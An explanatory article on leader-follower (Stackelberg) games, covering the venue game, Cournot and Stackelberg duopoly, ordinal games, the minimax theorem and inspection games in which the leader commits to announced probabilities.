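# Leader-follower games in which the follower responds faster than the leader

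## Leaders, followers and the speed of response

In a leader-follower game, one party makes a fixed choice, and another sees it and adjusts to it. These games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The standard model comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where one firm fixes its output and a rival then chooses its own. Researchers have since applied the model to supply chains, electrical grids and the defence of infrastructure against attack.

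The leader is the player whose choice is slow or hard to change, and the follower is the player who sees that choice and can still adjust. Being the leader does not imply power or skill. *Role Swap* (Libich, Macháček and Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of a government and its central bank. The government sets its budget once a year, whereas the bank's committee generally reconsiders the interest rate every month. The government is the leader because the bank can respond to a budget long before the government can respond to the bank.

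The slower player in effect moves first. In game theory, the order of play depends on what each player knows when choosing, and timing matters only insofar as it affects that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit itself months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has chosen, the game is simultaneous. Play can also be sequential when two people announce their plans at the same instant, if only one of them can change plans after hearing the other. That person then responds to a choice already in place.

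### A meeting at one of two venues

A player is any party that makes decisions in the game, such as a person, a firm or a country. An action is something a player can do. A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome for a given player, with larger numbers for outcomes the player prefers.

Payoffs are easy to confuse with money. Bonanno's open-access textbook (2015) illustrates the difference with the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, she gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own winnings can never do worse by stealing. But one who likes the equal division best, and would rather the other contestant got the money than nobody, should split whatever the other does. The rational choice therefore depends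 on a contestant's preferences as well as the prizes.

One small game introduces most of the remaining vocabulary. A football fan and a ballet fan want to spend the evening together. Each gets a payoff of 5 if they meet at that player's favourite venue, 2 if they meet at the other venue, and 0 if they end up apart. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, from a story R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. The payoffs are the ones Libich and colleagues use. In each cell below, the football fan's payoff comes first.

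| | Ballet fan goes to the football | Ballet fan goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football fan goes to the football** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Football fan goes to the ballet** | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

Suppose both players must choose at the same time, without communicating. A best response is a player's best choice given the other's choice, which in this game is always to go where the other person is going. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Both going to the football is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the ballet.

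In these two equilibria the players use pure strategies, each taking a definite action. The venue game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that pick among actions with stated probabilities. If the football fan goes to the football with probability *p*, the ballet fan's expected payoff is 2*p* from going to the football and 5(1 − *p*) from going to the ballet. The ballet fan has a reason to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which happens when *p* = 5/7. By the same calculation, the ballet fan goes to the ballet with probability 5/7, so each player goes to the other's favourite venue with probability 2/7.

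In the mixed equilibrium, the players meet at the football with probability (5/7)(2/7) = 10/49 and at the ballet with the same probability, so they end up apart about 59% of the time. Each expects a payoff of 10/7, or roughly 1.43, which is less than the 2 either would get by always meeting at the other's favourite venue. In the experiments that Libich and colleagues review, players chose their own favourite between 48% and 72% of the time and met at each venue only 20% to 25% of the time. These meeting rates are close to the 10/49 of the mixed equilibrium, though the wide range in players' choices would fit other explanations too.

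The simultaneous game thus has three equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one of them over the others.

### When one player cannot change course

Libich and colleagues illustrate a difference in flexibility by supposing that the ballet fan has a car and the football fan relies on public transport. A ballet fan who finds nobody at the theatre may still be able to drive to the stadium before kick-off, but the football fan, waiting for a bus, probably cannot make the opposite trip in time. In the extreme case, the car always gets there in time and the bus never does, so the football fan is the leader and the ballet fan the follower.

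Backward induction solves a game like this by working out what the last player to decide will do, then stepping back to the decision before. The ballet fan decides last. If the football fan is at the stadium, the ballet fan gets 2 by driving over and 0 by staying at the theatre, and so drives over. If the football fan is at the theatre, the ballet fan stays and gets 5. The football fan can foresee both responses, and chooses the stadium because it gives the football fan 5, compared with 2 at the theatre, so they both end up at the football.

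The ballet fan could instead plan to go to the ballet whatever the football fan does. If the football fan believes this, the best response is to go to the ballet too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. The ballet fan then gets 5 and has nothing to gain by switching. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game in which the follower gets their preferred outcome. However, the equilibrium depends on a threat that the ballet fan would not want to carry out, because once the football fan is at the stadium, the ballet fan gets 0 by going to the ballet and 2 by going to the football.

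Game theorists exclude such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The sequential venue game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies. The ballet fan always goes to the ballet in the first, always goes to the football in the second, and joins the football fan at either venue in the third. Only the third is subgame perfect.

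A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best choice, given that the follower will best-respond to it, and that response. In the venue game, both players go to the football, and the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2. The football fan, who leads, benefits from being stuck with that choice. The ballet fan loses the chance of a 5 but still does better than the 1.43 that each player can expect from the mixed equilibrium.

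All of this depends on the football fan really being stuck and the ballet fan knowing it. A commitment is a choice that a player cannot change, or can change only at a loss, after the other has responded. The economist Thomas Schelling, who made commitment central to the study of bargaining, explains it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) with the sale of a house. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the true figure and has no reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

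The trick can fail in several ways. The seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. If the seller never hears about the commitment, it only restricts the buyer. And if buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Something similar can happen in the venue game, when both players rely on the bus and each sets out for a different venue.

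### When the follower is indifferent

The definition of Stackelberg equilibrium is incomplete when a follower has two best responses that are equally good for the follower but very different for the leader. Suppose the ballet fan finds football so tedious that watching it in company is worth 0, the same as an evening apart. If the football fan goes to the stadium, the ballet fan is then indifferent between joining and staying away.

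The leader's best choice depends on how the follower breaks the tie. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower picks what is best for the leader, so the football fan goes to the stadium, the ballet fan comes along, and the football fan gets 5. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower picks what is worst for the leader. The football fan would then get 0 at the stadium, and so goes to the ballet for 2. The general definition in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) allows both outcomes because it requires only that the leader's choice be optimal under some tie-breaking rule.

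Most applied work adopts the strong version, even though a follower who cares only about their own payoff has no motive to break ties in the leader's favour. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) gives the usual defence: a leader who randomises can shift the probabilities slightly to give the follower a strict preference, with almost no loss in the leader's payoff. This works in the original venue game. If the football fan could commit to football with probability 5/7, the ballet fan would be indifferent, and the leader would expect 25/7 (about 3.57) if the ballet fan chose football but only 4/7 if the ballet fan chose ballet. Raising the probability to 0.72 makes the ballet fan strictly prefer football. A football fan who can commit would go further and choose football for certain.

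But the defence does not work for the ballet fan who gets 0 from football in any company. If there is even a slight chance of finding the football fan at the theatre, the theatre is strictly better, so no small shift will bring this follower to the stadium. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that in generic games, the leader can get as close as desired to the strong payoff even if the follower does not break ties in the leader's favour. "Generic" means, roughly, that the payoffs contain no exact coincidences. The ballet fan's payoff of exactly 0 is such a coincidence, since the ballet fan would go to the stadium if football in company were worth 0.01 and stay away if it were worth −0.01.

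### Rankings and exact payoffs

Payoffs are ordinal when they only rank outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a player prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences just as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Payoffs are cardinal when their relative differences are also meaningful.

The sequential venue game can be solved using only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Backward induction used three comparisons: the ballet fan compared 2 with 0 and 5 with 0, and the football fan compared 5 with 2. Any payoffs in the same order would lead both players to the football. The same is true of other finite games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, no player is indifferent between outcomes, and nothing is left to chance: payoffs in the same order give the same result. But the mixed equilibrium depends on the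 sizes of the payoffs, because its probabilities came from comparing 2*p* with 5(1 − *p*).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a systematic discipline in the 1940s, gave payoff numbers a meaning without claiming to measure pleasure. In their method, a player chooses between a middle outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the player's best outcome with probability *q* and the worst with probability 1 − *q*. The value of *q* at which the player is indifferent is the utility of the middle outcome, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. For the ballet fan with payoffs 5, 2 and 0, *q* is 2/5, so the fan is indifferent between meeting at the football and a lottery with a 40% chance of meeting at the ballet and a 60% chance of an evening apart.

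If a player's payoffs are 5, 2 and 0, the only meaningful information in them is that the middle outcome lies 2/5 of the way from the worst to the best. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves this fraction unchanged, so 53, 23 and 3 describe the same player. In this sense von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is fixed up to scale and zero point. Each player also has their own scale. A payoff of 5 for the football fan and 2 for the ballet fan shows that one got their best outcome and the other a middling one, but it doesn't show that the football fan is happier. To determine whether a player gains from leading, we therefore compare that player's own payoffs in different versions of the game.

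A player's utility shape is the spacing or curvature of their payoffs, beyond their ranking. It includes attitude to risk. For example, two people might be offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays either $50 or nothing. One may take the gamble once the chance of winning passes 40%, while the other, who is more cautious, requires 70%. Both rank the three sums identically, but their utility shapes differ.

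Changing a player's relative payoffs can have odd effects in the simultaneous game. Suppose the ballet fan cares more intensely about ballet, with payoffs of 10, 2 and 0. In the mixed equilibrium, the football fan must now go to the football with probability 5/6 to keep the ballet fan indifferent, so the probability of the football fan going to the ballet falls from 2/7 to 1/6. The football fan therefore goes to the ballet less often when the ballet fan values company there more, a prediction that Libich and colleagues find counterintuitive. In the sequential game the same change has no effect, because the ballet fan still prefers 2 to 0 and still goes to the football.

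Slowness helped in the venue game, but it can also hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three equally safe bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If each picks a bridge at random without knowing the other's choice, the fugitive escapes two times in three. If the fugitive had to commit to a bridge in plain view, the pursuer would wait there and the fugitive would never escape.

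A revision opportunity is a moment at which a player may change an action already announced. In the venue game, the football fan had no such opportunity and the ballet fan was certain to have one, so a ranking of the payoffs was enough. If the bus sometimes arrives in time, both players have to weigh probabilities again, and the exact sizes of their payoffs can affect where they meet.

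## Stackelberg's duopoly and why only the ranking of payoffs matters

Stackelberg built on a model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, that Augustin Cournot published in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (reprinted 2008). In the model, two people each own a spring. Their water is identical, so it sells at a single price, which falls as the total quantity on sale rises. Each owner chooses a quantity to sell and "independently" tries to make as much money as possible. Cournot stressed that word because two owners who came to an agreement would charge the same price as a monopolist.

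Suppose the price is 150 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to produce. If the two firms make *x* and *y* units, the first firm's profit is *x*(120 − *x* − *y*). For any given *y*, this profit is largest at *x* = (120 − *y*)/2. That formula is the firm's reaction function, and its graph is the firm's reaction curve. The second firm has the same reaction function with *x* and *y* swapped. The two curves cross only where both firms make 40 units. The price is then 70, and each firm makes a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600.

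Cournot showed how the owners would get there through a series of replies. If one firm starts at 60, the other's best reply is 30. The first firm then moves to 45, the second to 37.5, the first to 41.25, and so on towards 40 each. This outcome is now called a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who defined the concept more than a century later.

The firms would do better by making 30 units each and charging 90, for a profit of 1,800 each. But if one firm stays at 30 units, the other can earn 2,025 by making 45, which cuts its rival's profit to 1,350. Cournot concluded that only "a formal engagement" could hold the owners to the monopoly price.

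### When one firm anticipates the other's reply

In Cournot's model, each firm treats the other's output as given. Stackelberg asked what happens if one of them doesn't. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), he described a firm that sets its own output and expects its rival to adjust, which he called the position of independence. He described the dependent firm with the German verb *sich richten*, which his translators render as "to orientate oneself". The economist Wassily Leontief, reviewing the book in the 1930s, translated it as "to follow".

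The leader knows that if it makes *x* units, the follower will make (120 − *x*)/2, so the leader's profit is *x*(120 − *x*)/2, which is largest at *x* = 60. The follower then makes 30, and the price is 60. The leader earns 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the follower 30 × 30 = 900. Expanding is profitable for the leader because the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes, so the price falls by only half as much as it would if the follower's output were fixed.

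| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms agree to share the monopoly profit | 30 | 30 | 90 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cournot: neither firm leads | 40 | 40 | 70 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Stackelberg: firm 1 leads | 60 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Both firms try to lead | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with Cournot's outcome, the leader gains 200 and the follower loses 700. The leader's advantage depends on the firms choosing quantities, since a follower can do better than a leader when firms choose prices.

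Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader could earn 2,025 by cutting its own output to 45. If it could do so easily, the follower would respond with 37.5, and the two firms would repeat Cournot's steps until each produced 40. The leader earns its 1,800 only because it cannot easily change its output from 60. Wako and Ohta write in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* that a firm that wants to make its rival the follower has to invest aggressively and irrevocably, for example by accumulating stock or building a plant.

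Stackelberg doubted that any firm would accept the follower's role for long, because the follower earns less. If both firms act as leaders, each makes 60 units, expecting the other to make 30. The price then drops to the cost of production, and neither firm earns anything. He called this a Bowley duopoly, after the British economist Arthur Bowley. In a passage that Wako and Ohta quote, he predicted that even if one firm gave in, it would later try "to regain market dominance", and the struggle would start again.

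Stackelberg, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1931, saw this instability as a reason for the state to step in. The last chapter of his book discusses how economic policy can safeguard equilibrium, and ends with a model of "fascist corporative markets".

Later theorists mostly left out the struggle over which firm leads and used only Stackelberg's calculation. A Bowley duopoly is not a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm's output is a best response to what the other actually produces. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, concluded that Cournot's outcome will emerge if the firms play a dynamic game. The textbook version avoids the problem by assuming that something outside the model, such as a plant already built, has settled which firm leads.

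Wako and Ohta found a setting in which two leaders can coexist if a third party pays them. A single producer sells to two competing retailers. If customers will pay at most 150 and production costs 30 per unit, Wako and Ohta's formulas give a wholesale price of 90. If one retailer leads and the other follows, the retail price is 105, the retailers earn 450 and 225, and the producer earns 2,700. If both lead, they push the retail price down to 90 and earn nothing, while the producer earns 3,600. The producer can then pay each retailer 450, as much as a leader with a follower would earn, and keep 2,700. With one leader and one follower, topping up the follower to 450 would leave the producer only 2,475. Wako and Ohta see something like this in the Japanese beer and frozen food trades, where price wars have nearly wiped out retail margins and producers have reportedly paid rebates to cover retailers'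 losses.

### The ordinal result and its proof

As in the venue game, the solution depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

Let *L*(*a*, *b*) be the leader's payoff, and *F*(*a*, *b*) the follower's, when the leader chooses action *a* and the follower replies with *b*. Both players use pure strategies, the follower sees *a* before replying, and the leader knows how the follower ranks the possible replies. Suppose the follower has a single best reply *r*(*a*) to each *a*. A Stackelberg equilibrium is then an action *a*\* that maximizes *L*(*a*, *r*(*a*)), together with the reply *r*(*a*\*).

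A strictly increasing function gives a larger output for a larger input, so applying one to a player's payoffs can change their spacing but keeps their order. The equilibrium therefore stays the same if we replace the leader's payoffs *L* with *f*(*L*), where *f* is any strictly increasing function. It also stays the same if we transform the follower's payoffs, even with a different strictly increasing function *g* for each leader action.

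The proof follows the order of backward induction:

1. Fix a leader action *a*. The follower's transformed payoff from *b* is higher than from *b*′ exactly when *F*(*a*, *b*) is higher than *F*(*a*, *b*′). The best reply is therefore still *r*(*a*).
2. Since this holds for every *a*, the leader chooses among the same outcomes as before, one for each of its actions.
3. Of any two of these outcomes, *f*(*L*) is higher at the one where *L* is higher. The leader therefore still chooses *a*\*.

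The proof doesn't need either player's full ranking of outcomes. The follower only compares replies to the same leader action. Suppose the follower's payoff in the duopoly drops by 10,000 whenever the leader makes 60 units. The follower still replies to 60 with 30, because the drop is the same for every reply to 60.

The leader only compares outcomes on the follower's reaction curve, so its payoff when both firms produce 60 could be zero or minus a million without affecting its choice. But it compares those outcomes across its own actions, so we have to apply the same function *f* to all of its payoffs. A tax on the leader's output, for example, would change its ranking of those outcomes and could change the equilibrium.

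We can check the result using the logarithm of profit, which is strictly increasing in profit. A logarithmic payoff makes a player facing risk cautious, because each extra unit of profit adds less to the payoff than the one before.

| Leader's output | Follower's reply | Leader's profit | Logarithm of leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 1,350 | 7.21 |
| 45 | 37.5 | 1,687.5 | 7.43 |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 7.50 |
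| 75 | 22.5 | 1,687.5 | 7.43 |
| 90 | 15 | 1,350 | 7.21 |

Calculus gives the same answer when the leader can choose any output between 0 and 120. The logarithm of the leader's profit is ln *x* + ln(120 − *x*) − ln 2, and its slope, 1/*x* − 1/(120 − *x*), is zero at *x* = 60. If the follower also maximises the logarithm of its profit, which is ln *y* + ln(60 − *y*) when the leader makes 60, it still chooses 30.

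### Ties and other limits

The proof assumed that the follower always has a single best reply. Suppose the firms can only make multiples of 20 units. If the leader makes 60, the follower earns 800 whether it makes 20 or 40, but the leader earns 2,400 if the follower makes 20 and 1,200 if it makes 40.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes 60 and earns 2,400. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, as in a weak equilibrium, the leader does best by making either 40 or 80, and earns 1,600 either way. The leader is indifferent between the two, but the follower earns 1,600 if the leader makes 40 and only 400 if the leader makes 80.

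Both tie-breaking rules keep the result ordinal, because a strictly increasing function preserves ties and the leader's ranking is enough to identify which tied reply is best or worst for it. If the follower breaks ties by tossing a coin, the result depends on more than the ranking. Making 60 then gives the leader an even chance of 2,400 or 1,200. A leader who maximizes average profit makes 60, because the average is 1,800. A very cautious leader, whose payoff is −1 divided by the square of its profit, prefers a certain 1,600, even though both leaders rank sums of money identically.

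The other assumptions matter for similar reasons:

- A leader who can randomise has to compare lotteries over outcomes.
- If chance affects the outcome, for example because demand shifts after the firms have chosen, the players have to weigh good results against bad ones.
- A leader who doesn't know the follower's ranking has to guess how likely each reply is.
- A follower who makes mistakes also leaves the leader facing a lottery.
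- If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the game is simultaneous and may have only mixed equilibria.
- If the leader can change course at a cost, the size of that cost has to be compared with the size of the gain.

### Games defined by rankings alone

If a ranking is enough to solve a game, we don't need payoff numbers to describe it. Cruz and Simaan (2000), in *Ordinal games and generalized Nash and Stackelberg solutions*, developed a theory on this basis for political, social and large engineering problems, where it is often hard to write down a credible payoff function. In their ordinal games, each player ranks its own choices against the other player's choices. Cruz and Simaan define Nash and Stackelberg solutions for these games and find the conditions for existence and uniqueness "much less restrictive" than in games with numerical payoffs.

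*Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin, 2017) traces the earliest analysis of ordinal games to *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* (1992), which represents each player's preferences as a ranking of the cells in a table, without ties.

Pure Nash equilibria carry over unchanged to ordinal games, in which players only rank the outcomes. *A Complete Characterization of Nash Solutions in Ordinal Games* (Peterson, 2005), a thesis that Simaan supervised, illustrates this with the Cold War arms race. Each superpower most prefers to be the only one to arm, followed by both disarming, both arming and, worst of all, being the only one to disarm, so both arm. Peterson imagines a scholar who scores mutual arming at 6.9 for the United States, on a scale where lower is better. Any score from just above 5.3 up to 7.9 would have given the same result.

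Peterson also counted the ordinal games in which two players have two actions each. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Of these, 432 have one pure Nash equilibrium, 72 have two and 72 have none. Once we decide who leads, all 576 have exactly one Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower has one best reply to each action and the leader strictly prefers one of the two resulting outcomes. In this respect the Stackelberg solution suits ordinal games better than the Nash solution.

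To find Nash equilibria, Peterson needs only each player's ranking of its own actions for each fixed action of the other, which further reduces the number of different games to 16. This simplification does not work for Stackelberg equilibria, as a small version of the duopoly shows. The leader's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Follower makes 30 | Follower makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |
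| **Leader makes 60** | 1,800, 900 | 1,200, 800 |

In each column, the leader earns more by producing 40 than 60, so the only Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game is 40 each. A leader who moves first earns 1,600 by producing 40 and 1,800 by producing 60, so it produces 60. If the leader's 1,600 were raised to 1,900 and the follower's payoffs stayed the same, the ranking within each column and the Nash equilibrium would not change, but a leader who moves first would produce 40.

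Some later work does without payoff numbers, even for preferences that no numbers could represent. For example, if output and profit can vary continuously, no payoff function captures the ranking of a firm that cares about output first and uses profit only to break ties. *Ordinal Games* (Durieu and colleagues, 2008) extends several results about Nash equilibria to such preferences. One concerns games in which, roughly, a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. Under certain technical conditions, these games have a Nash equilibrium, and if they have several, there is a highest and a lowest one. *Generalized Ordinal Nash Games* (2023) studies when solutions exist if, in addition, the actions open to one player depend on what the others do.

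Ouenniche, Boukouras and Rajabi (2015), in *An Ordinal Game Theory Approach to the Analysis and Selection of Partners*, apply the approach to companies bidding for a public contract. A public body such as a city council ranks the companies' proposals and picks the best. The paper calls the council a "silent" player because its choice depends only on the proposals, and the council behaves much like a Stackelberg follower. The paper also extends the method to any finite number of players, whereas Cruz and Simaan considered only two. However, each company has to know its rivals' rankings, and real bidders may not know them.

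A mixed equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking. Ben Amor and colleagues describe an established firm and a newcomer who each choose packaging X or Y. The newcomer wants to look different, and the established firm wants the two products to look alike. Raising the newcomer's best payoff from 4 to 5 to 6 leaves the rankings unchanged, but the probability that the established firm chooses X in the mixed equilibrium falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.43. If the newcomer had to commit to its packaging first, both firms would choose X in all three versions.

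Ben Amor and colleagues propose an ordinal substitute for the mixed equilibrium. Each player grades its own actions by how ready it is to play them, rather than assigning them probabilities. Each player then judges a situation by its worst outcome, giving less weight to outcomes that the grades make less plausible. Such an equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find one quickly, but it may not offer much guidance. In a game where one player wins if their actions match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to be fully ready to play either action, and each rates this as no better than losing. The method also requires a common scale for plausibility and preference, which a plain ranking of outcomes doesn't provide.

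Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, shows why relying on exact payoffs can be dangerous. In the game below, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 7.8, 6 | 9.1, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8.1, 6 | 8.8, 6 | 7, 7 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Top and player 2 tosses a coin between Left and Center. Top is worth 8.5 on average to player 1, compared with 8.45 for the other rows. Adding 0.1 to player 1's payoffs for Middle and Bottom in the first two columns changes no ranking, but it makes both rows worth 8.55 and eliminates this equilibrium, leaving only Bottom and Right. If player 1 has the original game in mind and player 2 the modified one, they may end up at Top and Right, where both get 0.

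Conitzer lets the players hand over their choices to a mediator, who punishes anyone who refuses. He looks for arrangements that every player would accept under any payoffs consistent with the rankings. Such an arrangement exists whenever the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, and in some, but not all, other games. In this game, commitment would also solve the problem. If player 2 can see player 1's row before choosing, player 1 gets 6 from Middle, 7 from Bottom, and 8 or 9 from Top, depending on how player 2 breaks the tie. Player 1 therefore chooses Top in both versions, and player 2 gets 9.

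## Commitment to a randomised strategy

When the leader can only commit to a definite action, the result depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. Some leaders can also commit to probabilities. A customs office might announce that it will open one container in ten, chosen at random. Shippers know the odds when they decide what to pack, but they don't know which containers the office will open. The leader's commitment is a mixed strategy, and the follower responds to it before the leader's action is drawn. Both players have to compare lotteries, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

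### Order of play in zero-sum games

John von Neumann proved the central result about such commitments, the minimax theorem, in 1928, before Stackelberg's book. The theorem concerns zero-sum games, such as the one between the fugitive and the pursuer.

Suppose the river has two crossings, a stone bridge that always holds and a rope bridge that gives way half the time. The pursuer can guard only one. The table shows the fugitive's chance of escape, which the fugitive wants to raise and the pursuer wants to lower.

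| | Pursuer guards the stone bridge | Pursuer guards the rope bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Fugitive takes the stone bridge** | 0 | 1 |
| **Fugitive takes the rope bridge** | 1/2 | 0 |

If the fugitive has to choose a bridge openly, the pursuer guards it and the chance of escape is 0. If the pursuer has to choose openly, the best choice is to guard the stone bridge, since the fugitive could otherwise cross it safely. The fugitive then tries the rope bridge and escapes half the time, so each player does better by following.

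In pure strategies, following is never worse than leading in any zero-sum game. Suppose a player who leads can secure a payoff of *v* with some action. As a follower, the same player could ignore what the other has done, take the same action, and still get at least *v*. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the payoff to the player who chooses *a*, this means

max over *a* of min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ min over *b* of max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*).

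The left side is the player's payoff from leading and the right side the payoff from following, here 0 and 1/2. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern named the two versions in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In the "minorant" game the player chooses first and the opponent finds out the choice, and in the "majorant" game the opponent chooses first and the player finds out. A game is "strictly determined" if both versions give the same result.

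The bridge game is not strictly determined, but the order of play stops mattering if the leader can commit to probabilities. Suppose the fugitive leads and takes the stone bridge with probability 1/3, and the pursuer knows this. If the pursuer guards the stone bridge, the fugitive escapes only by taking the rope bridge and having it hold, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If the pursuer guards the rope bridge, the fugitive escapes over the stone one, again with probability 1/3. Now suppose the pursuer leads and guards the stone bridge with probability 2/3. The fugitive's chance of escape is 1/3 if he takes the stone bridge and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 if he takes the rope bridge, so it is 1/3 whoever leads.

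The minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If both players can randomise, each gets the same expected payoff from leading as from following, and this payoff is called the value of the game. The 2018 lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* point out that the player who moves second has no need to randomise, because once they know the other's probabilities, they can take whichever action has the highest expected payoff. Von Neumann's first proof used fixed-point arguments. He and Morgenstern later realised that the theorem also follows from the theory of linear programming, which is the practical way to compute commitments too.

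A fast reaction therefore gives no advantage in a zero-sum game, so long as the faster player sees only the probabilities. A pursuer who can see which bridge the fugitive has taken, and get there in time, always wins, as in the pure-strategy game. The slower player needs the draw to stay hidden until it is too late to respond.

The probabilities and the value both depend on the exact payoffs. If the rope bridge held four times in five instead of half the time, the ranking of the outcomes and the pure-strategy choices would stay the same. But the fugitive would take the stone bridge with probability 4/9, and the chance of escape would rise to 4/9.

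The theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many actions. Suppose each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities the leader commits to, the follower can make its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number, so randomising doesn't help the leader. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) proves that, in games where every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other, the minimax property holds for a game and all its subgames exactly when none of those subgames has the structure of the larger number game. Here a subgame is the game that remains when each player may use only some of the original actions.

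### An inspector who announces the odds

In a zero-sum game, two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, so the leader doesn't care how the follower breaks a tie. In other games the leader may care a great deal. The mathematician Michael Maschler used this in a 1966 study of inspections.

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, is meeting its obligations. Game theorists have applied the model to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. If the two choose simultaneously, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies because, whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching (*Inspection and crime prevention*, 2013). In the mixed equilibrium, inspections and violations each happen some of the time.

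A small case of the general model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows what commitment changes. A treaty runs for two periods, and the inspector can make only one visit. The inspectee wants to violate the treaty once. An undetected violation gives the inspectee 1 and the inspector −1. A detected violation gives the inspectee −1 and the inspector, who would have preferred no violation, say, −1/2. Full compliance gives both 0. The table shows the first period, with the inspector's payoff first.

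| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 1 | −1/2, −1 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The entries for compliance depend on what happens in the second period. If the inspector has already made the visit, the inspectee can safely violate then. If not, the inspector is certain to come in the second period, so the inspectee complies again.

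Suppose first that the players choose simultaneously. In equilibrium, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between violating then and waiting. The inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3. The expected payoffs are −2/3 for the inspector and 1/3 for the inspectee. Over the two periods, the probability of an undetected violation is 5/9 and that of a detected one is 2/9.

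Now suppose the inspector commits to the same probability of 1/3, using what von Stengel calls a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the inspectee can verify. The inspectee still expects 1/3 from either action, but the inspector gets −1/3 if the inspectee complies in the first period and −5/6 if it violates. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the action that is better for the inspector. The inspector can also ensure compliance by raising the probability slightly. At 0.34, the inspectee expects 0.34 from complying and 0.32 from violating, so it complies, and the inspector gets −0.34, slightly less than −1/3.

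Commitment halves the inspector's expected loss, from 2/3 to 1/3, and leaves the inspectee no worse off, although the inspector behaves as before. There are no detected violations, and an undetected one occurs only if the single visit falls in the first period, which has probability 1/3.

The inspectee might also like to announce a strategy, but it has promised to comply. According to the abstract of Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, the inspector leads because the other player cannot threaten by "explicitly saying that he will not keep his word".

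The probabilities depend on the size of the inspectee's payoffs. If the penalty for a detected violation were 2 instead of 1, the inspector could keep the inspectee indifferent by visiting with probability 1/4. The inspector's payoff for a detected violation has no effect on the commitment, because no violation is ever detected. That payoff matters in the simultaneous game, where the inspectee has to keep the inspector indifferent. If the inspector lost 0.1 instead of 0.5 from a detected violation, the inspectee's probability of violating in the first period would fall from 67% to 53%.

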